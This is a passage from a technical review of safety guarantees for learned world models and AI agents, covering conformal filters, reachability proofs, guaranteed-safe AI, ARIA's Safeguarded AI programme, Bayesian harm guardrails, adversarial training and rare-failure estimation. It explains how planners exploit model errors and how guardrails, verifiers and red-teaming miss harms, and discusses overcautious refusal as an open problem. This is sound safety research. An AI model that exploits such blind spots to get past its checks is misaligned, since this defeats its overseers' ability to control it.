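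Cao and Bansal measure prediction error as the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder then infers from the real observation. They compute a radius from recent errors and judge an action by the worst value of V within that radius of the predicted next state. After each step, they adjust the permitted miss rate, where a miss is an error larger than the radius. With their settings, a miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.04, which enlarges later radii, and a hit raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when there is one miss for every four hits, so the long-run miss rate is 20% whatever the data.

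They also cap the radius, because a very large one would include latent states that make no physical sense. The cap comes from calibration runs and does need exchangeability. Together, for a run of T steps in their simulation, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 95%, the share of steps with an error outside the set is at most

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T.

For 100 steps, this is 47%. The theorem also treats all steps alike, so the misses could all occur just before an accident. Cao and Bansal say that their method offers no formal safety guarantee, and that the filter can break exchangeability by taking recovery actions that were not in the calibration runs.

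The file agent is also limited because the radius can grow only after the model has made a visible mistake. A slippery floor causes such mistakes before a crash, which gives some warning. But if a full disk destroys the database in a single call, the first large prediction error occurs when the database is lost.

### Reachable sets and symbolic abstractions

The tools that bound the output of an image classifier can in principle also bound the output of a dynamics network. An engineer applies them to a region of latent states, then to the resulting region, and so on. If no region in the first H steps contains an unsafe state, the model cannot reach one within H steps. This guarantee is possibilistic, although if the model predicts Gaussian distributions, the engineer first has to cut off their tails.

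Extending it to the real world requires a bound e on the model's one-step error in every situation that can occur. Suppose also that the network never increases the distance between two latent states by more than a factor L. After k steps, the prediction is then off by at most

e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

With e = 0.01 and L = 1.2, the error bound is about 0.7 after 15 steps and 455 after 50. If the latent numbers mostly lie between −1 and 1, the second bound is useless. The bigger problem is e, because engineers can measure the largest error on their test data but not in situations that the data don't include.

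A symbolic abstraction avoids long chains of neural predictions by grouping latent states into a finite model that a computer can check exactly. Wang and colleagues mention VELM, a method that learns an interpretable model of the environment, computes which states the model can reach and uses the result to build a shield. Guarantees from such methods hold for the abstraction, so engineers also need to know how much it differs from the real world.

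Goodall and Belardinelli prove a bound on how much a model's errors can change the estimated risk. Let α be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world give to any set of next states, for any state and action. Over t steps, the probabilities they give to any set of paths differ by at most αt. If the model gives zero probability to harm and α is 10⁻⁴, the real risk over 100 steps is at most 1%. This can satisfy a limit on the probability of harm, but not a ban that requires harm to be impossible.

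Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, reports that learned models with a measurable abstraction error already exist. But estimates of this error usually assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored everything, and neither assumption holds while the policy is changing. In his example, a delivery robot has trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor and finds a rarely used shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it. As a direction for future research, Delgrange proposes that the verifier update its error estimates continuously and mark such routes as uncertified.

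### Why planners find the errors

The robot found the shortcut because it was searching for the best route, and the model's mistake made a dangerous route look like the best one.

Suppose the file agent can choose among 1,000 plans for a task. The world model correctly predicts a 0.1% chance of losing the database for 999 of them. The remaining plan deletes the originals while the archive job is still running, which destroys the database 90% of the time. No logged agent ever tried this plan, and the model predicts 0.1% for it too. The model's average error over all 1,000 plans is only 0.09 percentage points.

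The plan is also the fastest because it skips the wait. The agent considers a random sample of plans, discards any with a predicted risk above 1%, and picks the fastest of the rest.

| Plans considered | Chance that they include the bad one | Real probability of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.19% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 90% |

Every row uses the same world model, but an agent that barely searches meets the 1% limit, while one that searches thoroughly exceeds it ninety times over. A shield that uses this model would also approve the second agent's plan.

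The example assumes that the bad plan is attractive for reasons unrelated to the model's errors, as shortcuts that skip a precaution often are. Errors can also make a plan look attractive. If 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero, the estimate for the top-ranked plan will be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations on average.

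Wang and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that a model whose confidence is right on average may still be overconfident about the plans the planner selects. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's score. This works if the estimated uncertainty is high for the bad plan, but they cite experiments in which such estimates were unreliable enough to harm performance. They also recommend that safety layers rely on partly independent sensors and models. For the file agent, that might mean a rule outside the world model that blocks deletion until someone has verified the archive.

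### Failures under learned filters

Seo and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated robot arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, so that the top block ends up on the bottom one. They trained the world model on 3,000 runs, including failures, and tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
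| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter, no uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With total predicted variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The disagreement filter halved the failure rate and raised the success rate, but one attempt in five still failed, a rate far above any risk limit an engineer would set for a database. The last filter, which also treats ordinary randomness as a reason for caution, had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

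In a different arm task, Cao and Bansal found the same trade-off when they changed the model's time step or delayed its observations. The ensemble filter had the fewest failures but often stalled the arm. Their own filter had the highest success rate.

They then tested the filters on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes in each of three conditions with each of four filters, 480 runs in all. In ordinary conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failures. When the tomato jerked suddenly out of the dustpan, their filter and the ensemble filter still did well, but the other two mostly failed. When the model received images ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) old, the best competing filter rescued half as many runs as theirs. The size of that gap is uncertain with only 20 failures per condition,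 but the gap fits the slippery-car result, because old images look normal and the ensemble's models therefore tend not to disagree about them.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested their image-based shield on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. One safety rule required the submarine to avoid enemies, never run out of oxygen and surface only with a diver aboard. Averaged over five training runs, the shielded agent earned more reward than the alternatives and had a low violation rate. But DreamerV3 without a safety constraint also rarely broke this rule, because following it is close to playing well. The result shows that the shield does not have to reduce reward, but it is weak evidence that the shield prevents harm.

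### What the survey finds unsupported

Wang and colleagues' survey, which covers 163 works up to September 2026, finds that most studies measure only part of the path from a prediction to its consequences. Studies of models report prediction error or calibration without showing which errors changed a decision, and studies of behaviour count collisions without recording what the model predicted beforehand. Few measure both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the actual risk of the plans chosen from its predictions. Comparing the two would reveal the file agent's bad plan. The calibration results in the survey do not establish that models' confidence is accurate for rare hazards.

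They find even less evidence about models that keep changing. An update can alter the latent states and so invalidate the thresholds and error bounds that engineers computed for the old version. There is little direct evidence on automatically recertifying a world model after each update.

To fill the main gap, they recommend evaluating the same plans in the learned model and in an independent simulator or controlled testbed, then counting the plans that are safe only in the learned model. They say nobody has yet validated this proposal. For the file agent, testing all 1,000 plans this way would reveal the bad one if the second simulator represents an unfinished archive job correctly. A simulator trained on the same logs would probably repeat the error.

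## Guaranteed-safe AI proposals

Testing plans in a second simulator can expose errors in the first, but it can't show that none remain. Some researchers therefore want AI systems to come with a proof, or at least a calculated bound, about their effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a common framework for such systems. It compares AI to early bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

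### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three components:

- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
- A safety specification ψ assigns a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to every policy π and world model m.
- A verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m).

The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within a range that people have declared permissible. The world model should also include every future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects.

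All the main definitions of acceptable behaviour fit this scheme. Let ψ be the highest violation probability under any distribution the world model allows.

| World model returns | Permissible values of ψ | Resulting definition |
|---|---|---|
| one distribution | 0 to ν | a risk limit |
| a set of distributions | 0 to ν | worst case over models, risk limit within each |
| every distribution over the possible next states | only 0 | no unsafe state can be reached |

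A limit on expected harm fits Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal only if harm has a maximum, because they exclude unbounded specifications. They do so because a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely and then stop optimising for it. Capping harm makes the definition timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, since all disasters above the cap count as equally bad.

### Levels of assurance

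Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. World models have six levels.

| Level | World model | Example for the file agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | an agent trained on logs and deployed |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | a neural network that predicts the server's next state |
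| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | a network that should give weight to the manufacturer's model of disk failure |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | a graph in which administrators have checked every arrow |
| 4 | models with a proof that they soundly abstract the laws of physics | a model of the disk derived from its hardware |
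| 5 | none; the specification holds in every possible world | a proof that the agent never sends a delete command |

Level 5 is the most extreme form of the possibilistic approach, because it requires a specification to hold in every possible world. Few specifications can meet this requirement. "The agent never sends a delete command" can, because it concerns only the agent's output, but "the database survives" can't, because there is a possible world in which the server burns down.

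At level 1, a proof would inherit all of a neural simulator's errors. The test at level 2 helps only with phenomena that someone has already modelled. Even level 4 leaves gaps, because the laws of physics don't determine how full a particular disk is. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about toxicity, which depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 cover various kinds of testing. At levels 6 and 7 the verifier would cover every possible input if it ran for ever, and at level 8 it also reports how much it has not yet covered. Level 9 is a proved upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof. A proof that failure is impossible belongs at level 9 too, as a bound of zero. The scale therefore measures how strong the evidence is,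 not how strict the standard is, so a proof that the file agent's risk is at most 1% ranks as high as a proof that it is zero.

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need level 8 or above. They consider level 9 enough for a formal proof, because people need to trust only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

Specifications fall into eight levels. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets a rule written in ordinary language. Level 3 uses hand-written formal rules for limited properties. Level 4 also uses formal logic, but neural networks classify whether a concept such as "injured" applies. Level 7 would encode everything people want in every context. A specification at any of these levels can be possibilistic or probabilistic.

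### People as a set of possible behaviours

A world model often has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, since such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest using nondeterminism instead. The model lists a class of possible behaviours for each person, some possibly random, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the class.

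Suppose the file agent asks an administrator once per task to approve a repair that has a 5% chance of destroying the database. In the logs, administrators approve a tenth of these requests. If the model uses that frequency, the risk is 0.5% per task, which meets a 1% limit. If the model allows any response, the worst case is an administrator who always approves, so the risk is 5% and the agent fails to meet the limit.

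The logged frequency may not last, so the second calculation may be less unfair to administrators than it looks. A new agent may word its requests more persuasively, and people who have approved many harmless repairs may stop reading the requests. Nondeterminism covers these changes without anyone having to predict them. Its drawback is that the class has to exclude some behaviour before the agent can do anything risky. An engineer can sometimes enforce an exclusion by design, for example with software that rejects an approval unless a verified backup exists.

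The same system can use different levels for different parts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest demanding far more rigour for sensors than for social behaviour.

### What Safeguarded AI set out to prove

David Dalrymple, the davidad of the biased-coin example, designed a £59 million programme around these ideas at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, contrasts its goal with ordinary evaluations, which estimate how often a model gives unsafe answers to a finite list of questions. He wants a probability bound that holds for an infinite family I of plausible starting conditions:

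for every C in I, Pr(the trajectory is unsafe, starting from C) ≤ p.

This definition combines a worst case over starting conditions with a probability within each. For the file agent, C might include the free space on the archive disk. An almost full disk would barely affect the results of a test on typical servers, but the bound has to hold for that disk too if it belongs to I. Somebody still has to decide what is plausible, just as the designers of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety have to decide how hard a car can brake.

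The planned safeguard was a "gatekeeper" built from existing frontier models. One AI would help experts write a world model and specification that people could audit. Another would search for a proof of the bound, and a further process would train an easily verified controller. A more cautious backup controller would take over whenever verification failed. ARIA hoped to demonstrate this in at least one field, such as electricity grid balancing, and to persuade governments that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

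### How the programme changed in 2025 and 2026

The programme has since dropped much of this plan. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025) explained why ARIA had stopped the £18 million machine-learning project that was to build the gatekeeper's AI components. Frontier models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, so he thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to software tools for writing models and checking proofs.

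ARIA then cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids. It explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the programme was meant to offer a safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat, but risky dual-use models became openly available anyway. One first-round team, which works on medicine supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising applications. It is still working with companies to turn them into usable systems.

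Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, she judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It also continues to fund theory, though ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists several theory projects as closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory. A project on certificates for probabilistic systems is still active.

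According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, the agency is inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs and accepts applications on a rolling basis. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each system they verify. ARIA has not yet announced the winners of an earlier call for similar work.

The new direction also changes the standard in practice. A typical security proof gives a possibilistic guarantee: no input can make a program break a rule, given stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. Its world model is mostly the program itself, which people wrote and can inspect. As evidence that such proofs hold up against attackers, Ammann cites an earlier American programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The original goal, a probability bound for a neural controller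 in a partly learned model of a power grid, is much harder to achieve. The revised thesis keeps that kind of specification within the scope of the tools, but the demonstrations now start with software.

### The Bayesian harm bound

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a guardrail that doesn't use a fixed world model. Instead, it learns about the world from data and checks each action just before the agent takes it. They compare it to a committee whose members all hold different theories, one of which is true. If the committee always adopts the most alarming prediction, the real risk can't be higher than that prediction, whereas a vote could overrule the member who is right.

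The committee would almost never approve anything if it included every possible alarmist, so the guardrail first removes hypotheses that the data have made implausible. It works in four steps:

1. Give each hypothesis a prior probability before seeing the data.
2. Multiply each prior by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the observed data, then rescale the results to add up to 1. These are the posterior probabilities.
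3. Rank the hypotheses by posterior. Keep a hypothesis if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it.
4. Find the highest probability of harm that any remaining hypothesis predicts for the proposed action. Reject the action if this exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose the guardrail has three hypotheses about how often "archive first" destroys the database, and a test server has completed 100 archive calls without a loss.

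| Loss rate per call | Prior | Probability of 100 clean calls | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 84.5% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.366 | 15.5% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.0004% |

Let α be 0.01 and the threshold 0.5% per call. The guardrail drops the 10% hypothesis and keeps the other two. The worse of these predicts a 1% risk, so the guardrail rejects the call. If it averaged over the hypotheses instead, it would get a risk of about 0.15% and approve the call.

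More data can change the guardrail's decision. After 389 clean calls, the posterior probability of the 1% hypothesis falls below α. Only the harmless hypothesis is left, so the guardrail starts to approve archiving. If the true rate is 1%, approving is a mistake, but the probability of seeing 389 clean calls at that rate is only 2%.

Bengio and colleagues prove a general version of this. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis is never dropped, however long the guardrail runs. As long as the true hypothesis is kept, the real risk of an action is never higher than the guardrail's estimate. In the example, a δ of 5% and a prior of 0.3 require α to be below 0.015, so 0.01 is small enough.

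The proof tracks 1 divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis, which does not rise on average when the data come from that hypothesis. A positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, for the same reason that no rule for when to sell gives an expected profit on a share whose price does not rise on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth therefore always stays above δ times its prior, and so above α. The combined posterior in step 3 is never more than 1, so in that case the true hypothesis always passes the test.

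A simpler rule applies when the data are independent draws from one distribution. It picks the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, and uses that hypothesis's prediction. With enough data, the prediction is at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. The rule can also be far too cautious. In the example, the harmless hypothesis always has a product of zero, so the rule never picks it. The guardrail would keep using the 1% hypothesis and rejecting archiving, no matter how many clean calls there had been.

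### A true hypothesis with a tiny prior

Under a fourth hypothesis, archiving is harmless until the archive disk is full, and the next call then destroys the database. In this example the hypothesis is true, but the designers consider it far-fetched because no disk has ever filled up in the logs, and they give it a prior of one in a million.

The clean calls don't correct the designers' mistake. The full-disk hypothesis and the harmless one make identical predictions until the disk is full, so clean calls leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. With α at 0.01, the guardrail drops the full-disk hypothesis at the start. After 389 clean calls it approves archiving, and it will also approve the call that destroys the database.

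The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because its condition no longer holds. To keep the true hypothesis with 95% probability, α has to be below 0.05 × 10⁻⁶, or 5 × 10⁻⁸. With α that low, the guardrail needs about 1,600 clean calls, instead of 389, to drop the 1% hypothesis. It also has to keep every other hypothesis that fits the data and has a prior above roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸. One of these might be that the next call will trigger a hidden fault. Past calls can't refute that, and once the next call has gone well, a similar hypothesis about the following call replaces it. If the designers give each of these hypotheses a prior above that threshold, the guardrail never approves anything.

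If the recorded state includes the disk's free space, the full-disk hypothesis makes the guardrail only slightly less useful, because it predicts harm only when the space runs out. The guardrail can approve archiving on half-empty disks and reject it on full ones. This is the best case for the method, but it requires somebody to have thought of recording disk space and of treating a lack of it as a possible cause of loss.

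If nobody included the hypothesis, its prior is zero and no α is small enough to include it. Bengio and colleagues note that for independent data the posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. But the closest may be the hypothesis that archiving is harmless, which is true of almost every call.

More computing power doesn't solve this problem. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio hopes that safety will improve with computation, because larger or longer-trained neural networks can approximate the posteriors more closely. But even a perfect approximation would still depend on the designers' prior of one in a million.

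Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small simulated game. In each of up to 25 rounds, an agent chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward is too high. There are 1,024 hypotheses, all equally likely at first. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α near 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the hypotheses.

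With 1,024 hypotheses given equal priors, the theorem gives 95% assurance only if α is below about 0.00005, and the agent can hardly act at values that low. This was also an easy case, because the true hypothesis was always among the 1,024 and had the same prior as the others.

### Specifications that miss harms

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI can object that a proof covers only the harms in the specification. Suppose the file agent's specification requires a database file to exist at the end of each task, which a truncated copy would satisfy. If leaving truncated copies is the fastest way to finish, an agent that searches well will find this method, and the verifier will correctly certify that the result meets the specification.

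Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a general definition of harm as a starting point. An event causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default level and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a truncated copy is worth 0.4 and a complete one 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making the truncated copy causes harm if the default is 0.5 but not if it is 0.3, although the customer loses the same amount of data in both cases. People therefore have to choose the default for each context, and that choice can determine whether an event counts as harmful.

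They reply that nearly every approach to AI safety needs a formal statement of what the system should do. That is true of any system trained to optimise a score, but it shows only that the difficulty is common. They also suggest that AI can propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two of them conflict. This should help with oversights like the truncated copy, but it can't settle disagreements about what counts as harm.

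A better reply is to write narrower specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. An engineer can write that rule as a list of sequences, whereas a rule against making anything harmful to health would need a model of human disease. A narrow proof leaves many harms uncovered, but people can see which ones and protect against them in other ways.

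Even a narrow rule has to be translated into formal language. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that approving a formal version of a requirement does not prove that it matches the original; that remains a matter of evidence and judgement. The verifier may also have faults, and engineers often support its soundness with tests and reviews rather than a proof.

### Proofs that hold only in the model

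The most important objection for learned world models is that a proof about a model does not guarantee anything about the world if the model is wrong. Some critics add that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that engineers can include their doubts about the model in the guarantee. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that someone has proved that a policy meets its specification for n steps in the model. We should then believe that it will do so in the real world with probability at least

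(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 10⁻⁴ and n is 10,000, this comes to about 37%. For the file agent, 10,000 steps are only 100 tasks.

| Chance of model error per step | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 99.0% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.99% | 99.0% | 37% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.0% |

The table applies even if the proof shows that a loss is impossible in the model. Once the engineer admits some doubt about the model, the possibilistic proof supports only a probabilistic claim about the server. To claim a risk of at most 1% over 10,000 steps, the engineer would need evidence from outside the proof that the model is wrong less than about once in a million steps.

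The formula also assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that there have been no errors so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, exactly one error could occur at a random point in every run of 10,000 steps, leaving no chance of an error-free run. At the other extreme, if all the steps share a single possible flaw, the model is right throughout with probability 99.99%.

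The remaining 63% is not the probability of losing the database, since most errors in a model are probably harmless. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses arguments that a particle accelerator could not destroy the Earth, gives a way to include this. If X is a disaster and A is the event that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

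Suppose a proof bounds the risk of losing the database at 10⁻⁹ per task, and the engineer is 99.9% sure that the proof and its model are sound. If either is wrong, the risk is 1%. The total risk is then about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the figure in the proof, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the proof or model is wrong. Proving a bound of 10⁻¹² would barely change the total.

The formula from Dalrymple and colleagues is more pessimistic, because it allows for a violation whenever the model is wrong. If only 1% of runs with a model error end in a loss, the risk over 10,000 steps is about 0.6% rather than 63%. But the engineer has to know that percentage and can't get it from the model, because it concerns exactly the situations that the model gets wrong.

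Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and in that case the world must be predictable enough to model. But a plan can succeed even if the planner ignores most side effects, whereas a safety proof has to cover every side effect that the specification counts as harm. A powerful AI might also predict the world with a model that nobody can audit. And the reply does not apply to ordinary accidents, such as a full disk.

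They also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write a model down, but it gives no reason to think that ε is small. An administrator who reads "archiving always leaves the database intact" may remember that this can be false when the disk is full.

The proposals also recommend limiting how long a proof must remain valid. A system could run for a fixed period and stop unless someone verifies it again, while a monitor looks for signs that the model is wrong. With ε at 10⁻⁴ per step, a 100-step period is guaranteed to be safe with at least 99% probability. Over 100 consecutive periods, that guarantee falls to about 37%, unless the checks between periods find errors before they cause harm. A monitor can do this for a disk filling faster than the model predicts, but not for a fault whose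 first sign is the harm itself.

### Systems that refuse to act

Each allowance for uncertainty about the model makes a guaranteed-safe system more cautious, because the system may have to assume the worst about administrators, starting conditions and every plausible hypothesis at once. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, and ask whether anyone can limit how much a guardrail overestimates harm. They suggest that the system could learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, much as the file agent could learn about the "purge" command from an administrator.

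Refusing to act can be dangerous. The simulated game ends if the guardrail rejects all ten actions in a round, but a self-driving car in traffic can't just stop acting, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup controller that can bring it to a safe state. The backup needs its own guarantee and has to work in the situations where the main model has failed. This is easier to arrange for a car that can pull over, or a file agent that can halt, than for a controller that balances a power grid.

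For ARIA's specifications, Dalrymple proposes limiting the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A ban on losing a database would rule out every action, even halting, because the server might catch fire. Under Dalrymple's rule, a fire that would have happened anyway doesn't count, so halting is always acceptable. But this holds even when halting causes harm. If a grid controller stops work during a storm and a hospital loses power as a result, it has still met the specification. The specification therefore needs a separate requirement that the system does its job.

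## Testing a trained model on every input or on typical ones

Alignment researchers also separate safety from usefulness when they train a model. Paul Christiano proposed that a model should behave acceptably on every input, while it only has to be useful on average. Evan Hubinger, who developed the idea at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, quotes two conditions for a notion of acceptability in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*:

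- People can be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average.
- Requiring a model to always behave acceptably doesn't make a hard problem much harder.

The first condition rules out notions that are too weak, and the second those that are too strict. "The database is never lost" fails the second, because no agent can prevent every server fire. Hubinger counts honest mistakes as acceptable, as well as failing to do anything interesting. If a disk fails without warning, the file agent may have behaved acceptably even though the data are gone, but deliberately deleting the only copy would be unacceptable. Like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, this standard avoids the paralysis objection by ignoring harms that aren't the system's fault. It is still possibilistic about inputs, since a model fails if even one input leads to unacceptable behaviour.

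### Relaxed adversarial training

Rewarding acceptable behaviour during training gives only an average-case guarantee, and only if the inputs in deployment resemble those in training. Adversarial training goes further by having an adversary search for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, then penalising the model for that behaviour. But nobody can construct some of these inputs in advance, such as a future situation in all its detail. Christiano proposes letting the adversary describe a kind of input instead, which he calls a pseudo-input. For the file agent, the adversary could describe "requests that arrive while the archive disk is full" without anyone having to fill a disk.

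In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 if an overseer judges the model unacceptable on the description and 0 otherwise. The adversary can't be free to give any description it likes, because every model behaves unacceptably on "inputs that make the agent destroy data", by definition. Hubinger mostly replaces this restriction with probabilities. If α is the adversary's description, the penalty for a model M is

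P(α) × P(M behaves unacceptably, given α),

where both probabilities refer to inputs in deployment. An amplified version of M estimates them, for example people who work with the model and with tools for inspecting it.

Suppose the archive disk is full for one request in 1,000, and the agent deletes files without a backup on half of those requests. The penalty is then 0.0005, the probability that a request fits the description and the agent misbehaves on it. It therefore can't exceed the total probability of misbehaviour, but it can be much lower. If the agent has ten separate faults of this size, the total is 0.005, while the penalty for a description that covers only one of them is still 0.0005.

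The penalty no longer matches the original aim of acceptable behaviour on every input, because it hardly changes if the model behaves unacceptably on an input to which the overseer assigns a probability of one in a trillion. The overseer also needs good estimates for situations that never arose in training. Because it is built from the model it oversees, Hubinger needs a further argument that an unacceptable model won't produce an unacceptable overseer.

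### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Unless a model behaves acceptably on every input, the probability that it behaves acceptably depends on what users type. Suppose that one request in a million contains a phrase that makes the file agent delete the database. If the phrase spreads online and 1% of requests come to contain it, the unchanged model's failure rate rises ten-thousandfold.

Language models usually add a second source of chance because they choose each token (a word or part of one) at random from a distribution, so the same request can lead to different outputs. As in neural world models, softmax gives every output a nonzero probability unless developers cut off the unlikely tokens. Models without this cutoff therefore all fail the every-input standard if it is taken literally. A workable version limits the probability of unacceptable output for each input, which makes it worst-case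 over inputs and probabilistic over outputs.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much the second source matters in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests, without using tricks to get around that training. They first generated one response per request by always choosing the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 random responses to each request.

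| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try | At least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column may overstate the problem, because an automated judge decided which responses were harmful. A judge that flags one in 10,000 harmless responses would flag at least one response to 63% of requests even if every response were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Still, testing one response per request can't show that a model never gives harmful ones.

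### Sampling, searching and proving

Engineers have three main ways to check a trained model. They can sample inputs from a chosen distribution and count failures, search for an input that causes a failure (red-teaming), or try to prove that the model behaves safely on every input in a set.

| Method | If it finds a failure | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled evaluation | an estimated failure rate for that distribution | an upper bound on the rate for that distribution |
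| Red-teaming | proof that a bad input exists | little information about whether one exists |
| Verification | a counterexample | a proof for every input in the set, if the method finishes |

One successful attack refutes the claim that a model is acceptable on every input, but it doesn't establish how often the model fails, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. An attacker may find a request so strange that no user would type it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can also miss failures because it covers the wrong inputs or gets stuck.

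A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret because its value as evidence depends on the searcher. If each new kind of failure takes twice as long to find as the last, doubling the length of the search finds only about one more kind, however many remain. Verification avoids this problem for the inputs it covers, but "acceptable" seldom has the mathematical definition that the tools require.

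In a 2022 experiment, sampling ordinary inputs and searching for failures gave different pictures of the same model. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had one language model continue pieces of fiction and trained a second to reject continuations in which somebody gets injured. People attacked the second model by hand and with a rewriting tool, software paraphrased the successful attacks, and the researchers trained the second model on the results. Even before this adversarial training, filtering had cut the share of continuations with injuries on ordinary prompts from about 2.4% to 0.003%, close to the smallest rate the researchers could measure. The adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary prompts. It doubled the average time an attacker needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without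 it, but the model remained far from acceptable on every input.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Developers often report a failure rate of zero when a sampled evaluation finds no failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object that "zero is not a rate". In their main example, a model must compare two secret codes without leaking information through the time it takes. The original model and a version with extra security training typically both complete 2,000 trials without a failure, so those trials can't show whether the training helped. It took a few hundred thousand trials to show that it did.

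Importance sampling can reduce that number. The engineer makes an altered copy of the model that fails more often, samples from the copy, and gives each failure a weight:

estimated rate = (1/n) × the sum, over all failures, of P(output under the original) / P(output under the copy).

Suppose the file agent chooses direct deletion on one request in 100,000 and the altered copy chooses it on one in ten. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the copy should contain about 100 deletions, each with a weight of 10⁻⁴. The estimated deletion rate is 100 × 10⁻⁴ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁵, which matches the original agent's true rate. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the original agent would probably contain no deletions.

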